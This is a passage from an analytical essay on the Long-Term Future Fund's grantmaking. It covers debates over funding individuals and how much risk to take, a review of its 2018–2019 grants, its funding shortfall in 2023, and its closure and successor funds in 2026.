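By September 2023, close to the early end of Gleave's range, the fund still had plenty of good individuals to support. A questioner in Linch's thread quoted the fund as saying that it was short of money partly because many participants in SERI MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, had applied for grants to continue their research. The fund described these applications as "of higher-than-usual quality", which supports Gleave's belief in mentoring, although the programme may just have selected good people. The number of participants who needed grants afterwards also suggests that mentoring had expanded faster than jobs.

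A fund manager in the same thread wrote that most of the LTFF's grantees in academia did not really want to become professors. They had often gone to graduate school because it was one of the few places with good technical mentoring in subjects close to AI safety. Their choices suggest that they valued mentoring enough to put up with academia and its incentives.

Individuals were still prominent a year later. Of the nine borderline cases in the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2024 post, eight paid living or study costs for individuals or small teams, and the other was a community-building project in Southeast Asia. The cases were hand-picked, so they are weak evidence about the fund's grants as a whole.

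Another hint is that three of the managers, Gleave, Bergal and Habryka, did not choose long-term independent research themselves. In July 2022 Gleave co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and became its chief executive, according to Longterm Wiki. Bergal was working at Open Philanthropy by 2023, and Habryka was still running the organisation behind LessWrong. All three could get good jobs, though, so their choices are weak evidence about people who could not.

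By 2026 other funders had started large programmes for career changes and technical AI safety, as the Long-Term Future Fund noted when it closed, so the gap Habryka had described in 2020 was smaller. The fund also listed grants to individuals among those that could be legally complex for CEA. Some of these unusual grants had taken a disproportionate amount of time.

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, in the same year, it argued that "What's scarce is organizations". It expected wealth from AI companies to bring far more donations than the field could use, because there were too few organisations to hire people and run projects with the money. Fellowships, courses and training grants already helped people enter the field, but there was much less support for founders. Many potential founders would not give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising,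 and a first grant of $25,000 often decided whether a pilot project happened.

This partly supports both Gleave and Linsefors. Gleave had wanted to put more effort into expanding organisations, while Linsefors had argued that organisations grow out of small, informal beginnings. The new fund planned to keep supporting individuals and expected most grants to be below $150,000. It also worried that slow funding could push applicants into a doctorate or a secure job, where they might do less good. Gleave, however, had recommended a doctorate to most newcomers.

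The argument does not show whether Gleave's forecast was right. EA Funds compared the number of organisations with the money it expected, while Gleave had compared their growth with the supply of people. EA Funds was also raising money for this kind of work, and did not say how many applicants there were for each job. Still, if organisations had outgrown the supply of people by 2026, there would probably be complaints about unfilled posts. With a year of his range left, the forecast looks more likely to be wrong than right.

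There is even less evidence on whether people do better work inside organisations. Bergal later counted the grants to Miles and Kosoy among the fund's great ones, and a 2021 review looked at how some older grants had turned out. But we can't tell from a successful grant what the same person would have done in a job. No one seems to have compared the LTFF's independent researchers with similar people hired by organisations.

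The fund could use its scores to run a partial test, following applicants who narrowly passed or narrowly missed the threshold. But this would mostly measure the value of getting a grant, because some rejected applicants would have worked independently with other funding and some successful ones were at universities.

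## How much risk to take and how much more money the fund could use

Gleave said in December 2020 that people complained to the Long-Term Future Fund about it taking too much risk about twice as often as they complained about it taking too little, though people who write in may not be typical donors. In the fund's AMA thread, however, both people who raised the subject wanted the fund to take more risk. One expected to have a lot of money to give away soon, but hesitated to give it to the fund because the managers seemed unwilling to bet on applicants they didn't know well.

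Gleave replied that the fund was "fairly close to risk-neutral". A risk-neutral funder looks only at the average result, so it values a one in ten chance of doing 100 units of good the same as a certainty of doing 10. He made an exception for projects that might do serious harm. If several funders are considering such a project, the most optimistic one may pay for it even when the others have rightly refused, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. He estimated that caution about this affected less than 10% of the fund's decisions, though more in biosecurity, policy and community building.

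Gleave also expected most projects to do little for the long-term future, since otherwise somebody would already have dealt with the biggest risks. Suppose an applicant sees a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, or 10 units on average, and the fund wants an average of at least 5. If Gleave puts the chance at 2%, he expects only 2 units and rejects the project even if he is neutral about risk, though to the applicant he looks too cautious.

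Checking how rejected projects turn out would help tell the two apart. Gleave knew of none that had gone really well, but he had not looked systematically, and he would have heard only about those that someone else had funded. He advised donors who knew more than the managers about a particular person to fund that person themselves. To keep the tax relief, they could enter a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and the winner decides where all the money goes. Gleave had spent 45 hours allocating the money from a 2017 lottery.

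### Whether donors made the fund too cautious

Linch Zhang, who later worked for the fund, suspected that the need to please donors was making its grants too safe. The fund was supposed to find good projects that ordinary donors could not judge, but when he read the three reports from 2020, no grant looked obviously dumb to him, and he confidently disagreed with only one. If a grant had to look good both to donors at a glance and to managers after careful study, the fund would miss good projects that only the managers could recognize.

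Zhang suggested borrowing a rule from Open Philanthropy. By his summary, the foundation's main decision-makers had to support half of a grantmaker's grants and be able to imagine supporting another 40% if they knew more. The grantmaker could spend up to 10% on projects that the decision-makers might not find exciting at all.

He worried more about legibility than risk. A donor can easily understand why someone would fund a vaccine that will probably fail. But Kosoy's $100,000 grant for mathematical research was hard for almost anyone to assess, including Habryka, who recommended it. That grant was in one of the reports Zhang had read, so the fund was still making grants that donors had to take on trust.

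Gleave defended legibility, arguing that organisations generally work better when others can hold them to account, and that outsiders cannot do this without knowing the reasons for a grant. He also thought it sensible for donors to give less when they know much less than the managers. To use invented figures, if grants that are easy to explain do 10% less good per dollar but attract 20% more donations, the fund does 8% more good in total (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). He said he would vote much the same way with his own money, except that he takes more care over conflicts of interest when the money is the fund's. When a grant took too much background to explain in a short write-up, the managers could recommend it to a private donor.

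One commenter thought that checking results afterwards would make the fund more accountable than explaining every decision in advance, and that donors might trust the managers if they explained a good share of their grants.

Habryka agreed with Zhang. He wrote that pressure towards safer grants had "reduced the expected value of the fund by a lot" and was one reason he had become less involved. He considered Alex Zhu's departure a great loss in this respect. Vollmer thought the fund might be slightly too cautious and could perhaps lower its threshold a little.

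Oddly, two members of the same small committee disagreed about whether donors influenced its votes. Habryka had taken most of the criticism for the April 2019 grants. Gleave joined a year later and described his own taste as fairly conservative, so there may have been fewer grants that he wanted to make but felt he couldn't. But Habryka did not name any project that the fund had lost this way, so it is hard to tell how much he meant by "a lot".

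A commenter called xccf made a more radical case for risk under Asya Bergal's March 2021 post, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*. They wanted the fund to support anyone above a certain level of talent and worry less about the project. They argued that academic reviewers, who judge finished work with more time and expertise than the fund's managers had, still rejected at least 34 pieces of research that later won Nobel Prizes. Bergal replied that the managers did give talent a lot of weight, but that amateurish work in a young field puts off the able people it needs. Her example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, which most scientists are still very sceptical of.

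The Nobel examples show that reviewers miss good work, but not how much bad work they would have to accept to miss less of it. Bergal did not think poor grants would usually do as much damage as in cryonics.

### How the older grants turned out

Ozzie Gooen suggested that someone check the fund's past grants, and Nuño Sempere (2021) did so for the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. About two years after the grants, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and compared what he found with what the fund could have expected. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and judged the other 23 as follows.

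| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%), with about 41% of the money, met or beat expectations, but Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate". He did not explain the figure, but he may have included in the total the five grants he had left out, which would give 39% of the grants and 33% of the money.

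The six grants with little information affect the success rate more. It is 48% if all of them failed and 74% if all of them succeeded. Sempere first took a lack of information online as a sign of failure. He changed his mind after contacting some grantees, because several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks, but he published two. Robert Miles received $39,000, and the nine videos he made over the next two years averaged 107,000 views each, compared with about 20,000 before. Sempere rated this grant better than expected, although he did not know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. An effective altruist and rationalist centre in Moscow received $50,000, which kept it open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. He rated that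 grant about as successful as expected.

Sempere was disappointed by the overall success rate but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate alone cannot show this, because hits-based giving depends on how good the best few results are, and a fund could succeed with half its grants without ever having a large success. He also found that people who had already done similar work did much better. This is a reason to prefer experienced applicants, but if nobody funds first attempts, only people who can afford to work for free will get experience.

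Commenters pointed out that the fund had changed a lot since 2018, so the results are weak evidence about the team that answered questions in 2020. Sempere had also received a grant from the fund in 2020. Still, his review covers many of the grants that donors had criticized most harshly, and it supports Zhang's view that donors had judged them too quickly. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review.

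### A second fund for cautious donors

Vollmer wanted to split the LTFF into a "legible longtermist fund" and a "judgment-driven" one. Gleave had suggested much the same. One commenter said they were uncomfortable recommending EA Funds to friends who liked effective altruism but were not part of the movement, and would welcome a more conventional option to suggest.

The simplest version of the new fund would give a tenth of its money to each of the ten best longtermist organisations. The commenter worried that this could mislead donors, because Open Philanthropy might respond by giving those organisations less. In that case, a donation to the fund would just save Open Philanthropy money. Someone replied that the fund could explain this openly.

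EA Funds never set up the second fund. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, understood that EA Funds had lacked the capacity. Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform and recommends charities and funds, created the Longtermism Fund instead with Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The new fund was meant for organisations whose work was understandable to most interested donors, and it did not take applications. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022) named the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as a likely recipient. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds had helped plan the fund and welcomed an option that was "less weird than LTFF".

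When Sempere asked whether the best projects might be too hard to explain for the new fund to support, Townsend said he might share that intuition about some of the LTFF's small grants. He argued that Longview could pass such projects on to other funders. The new fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund by November 2023, when *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) recommended it to donors.

The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) did what Vollmer had proposed and found the donors he had expected. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) reports $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, about as much as the LTFF had spent in a typical year before 2021. But the ECF, which had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022, has also closed. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page explains that running a public fund well takes sustained attention, and that Longview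 is better at advising major donors.

A separate fund for cautious donors should have freed the LTFF to take more risks. But the LTFF ran short of money a year after that fund opened, so it had strong reason not to put off any donors.

### The $2 million estimate

A questioner in 2020 asked about the LTFF's room for more funding, meaning how much more it could spend without getting worse results. Bergal answered that she could use about $2 million over the next year without lowering the fund's standard for grants. The fund had about $315,000 at the time.

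She started from recent spending of about $500,000 a round. The November round had cost about that much even though the managers had postponed two large decisions and several good applicants had found money elsewhere just before the fund replied. If good applications kept coming at the same rate, she expected to spend $600,000 to $700,000 a round, or $1.8 to $2.1 million over three rounds. Another manager also guessed $2 million, while a third thought slightly above $1.5 million was more likely.

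The fund was not very short of money. Bergal expected it to receive about $1.6 million in donations in 2020. If donors gave the same amount in 2021, it would have about $1.9 million including its balance, only $100,000 less than she wanted to spend. She preferred to have more than that, so that the managers could encourage people to apply without worrying about running out. If the fund ever had far too much, it would tell donors, and might lower its bar for grants after consulting the largest donors.

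Vollmer thought the managers' time limited the fund more than money did. Gleave said the same about active grantmaking, and explained that each new manager made the committee harder to coordinate. Vollmer was thinking of hiring a full-time grantmaker and setting up several committees. He suggested that the fund could aim to give out $15 million a year by 2025, provided the grants stayed as good and there were enough ideas and people to fund. He had not yet discussed this idea with the managers, and it would have required the fund to grow by nearly 60% a year for five years. He also wondered whether EA Funds should concentrate on grantmaking at all, since other funders were expanding.

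### Growth, delays and the shortage of 2023

Bergal's estimate was out of date within four months. On 29 March 2021, she wrote that the current round alone would probably cost $1.5 to $2 million, most of what the fund then had. The round had received 129 applications, and the average request had risen from about $50,000 in April 2019 to about $80,000. She now thought the fund might spend $4 to $8 million that year without lowering its standards. The May 2021 payout report put the round's final cost at $1.65 million, over 80% of what she had originally expected to need for the whole year. It also widened the year's forecast to $3 to $8 million.

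She had expected more good applications, but not nearly this many. EA Funds had promoted the fund heavily, and people were asking for higher salaries and longer grants. When a commenter asked whether standards had fallen, Bergal said the old team would have made similar decisions. But one manager felt less able to keep track of the round than before, after the committee moved its discussions from one spreadsheet into separate documents.

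By a later count, the fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023. The average grant shrank slightly, from about $38,000 to $35,000, so all the growth came from making more grants. This meant far more work for the managers, who went from receiving roughly three applications a week in 2020 to about 17. The bar for funding was also lower for much of the later period, so the $9.1 million does not show how much the fund could have spent at its 2020 standard.

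Applicants waited longer for replies, and donors learned less about where their money went. Bergal posted payout reports for May, July and December 2021, but her next one was for April 2023. EA Funds had also let grantees opt out of public reports. Several people had told the managers that they were not applying because of the public reports, for example because they needed money for mental health support and did not want future employers to know. Bergal thought funding more people was worth the loss of openness. Gleave had argued in 2020 that donors give less when they are less informed, and the fund would soon badly need donations.

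In 2023, the fund put some grants on hold because it was short of money. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, EA Funds asked for about $2.7 million for the LTFF over six months. The fund expected to receive only $720,000 in that time, or about $1.4 million a year, slightly less than Bergal had expected for 2020. Ordinary donations had apparently not grown with the fund's spending, and the fund had come to depend on larger sources.

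Open Philanthropy had been one of them. By then it also employed Bergal, and the two organisations wanted to be more independent of each other. EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down as chair over the following months, and that Open Philanthropy would match donations from the public. So the fund needed to persuade more donors while losing its chair and working through many more applications.

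The LTFF almost certainly never reached Vollmer's $15 million a year. Over its whole life, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds.

### The closure in 2026

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund by then, announced its closure on 11 August 2026, the date given on the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page. The fund still had about $3.7 million, nearly twelve times as much as in December 2020, so it did not close for lack of money.

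In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh gave his own reasons for closing the fund, and warned that the other managers might not share all of them. The managers had other work they thought was more valuable. He also thought the field needed people who could spot important overlooked ideas more than it needed extra hours of evaluation. In his view, full-time grantmakers were badly placed to spot such ideas because they spent too little time building organisations or doing research. In 2020, Vollmer had hoped that full-time staff would solve the fund's main problem.

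Parikh's last reason concerned risk. Many of the grants he found most exciting were legally complicated for CEA or could damage its reputation, such as grants to companies or for work close to politics. EA Funds and CEA had announced that they were preparing to merge, with a target date of 1 July 2025. Over time, Parikh noticed that he was limiting the grants he would consider to fit what CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work that way. Zhang had worried in 2020 about pressure from donors, while Parikh described pressure from the fund's host organization.

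The managers decided to give about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, funders giving away $6 million and $2 million would pay $30,000 and $10,000 towards a $40,000 project. Parikh expected the first round to distribute $15 to $25 million from funders including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. That one round could match or exceed what Vollmer had once hoped the LTFF would spend in a year.

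Habryka would help decide how to spend the LTFF's money on his own platform. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved but pointed out that fees were the smaller problem, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Donors had raised the same concern in 2019.

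The remaining $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day under Lowe Lundin. Lundin had run an AI grants programme at another foundation. Parikh did not want to give the new team the LTFF's name, because the LTFF's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people and the new team had not yet earned its own reputation. Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

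The new fund is only for work on advanced AI and its effects. It will support projects on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where they involve AI, which avoids the earlier confusion among donors about pandemics. EA Funds gave it a full-time team and promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. The reports are to explain selected grants and give totals that include confidential ones. Like the LTFF, the new fund would practise hits-based giving.

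*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* announced that Giving What We Can's recommendation of the LTFF would not carry over to the LTFF's successor. Since 2023, Giving What We Can had divided its own fund for catastrophic risks between the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which were now closing. It approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation in 2026. The Transformative AI Fund agreed to be evaluated in early 2027, when it should have some grants to examine. Donations received before October 2026 would still go to the two original funds for their final rounds, but much or all of the money received later would have to wait for the new evaluations.
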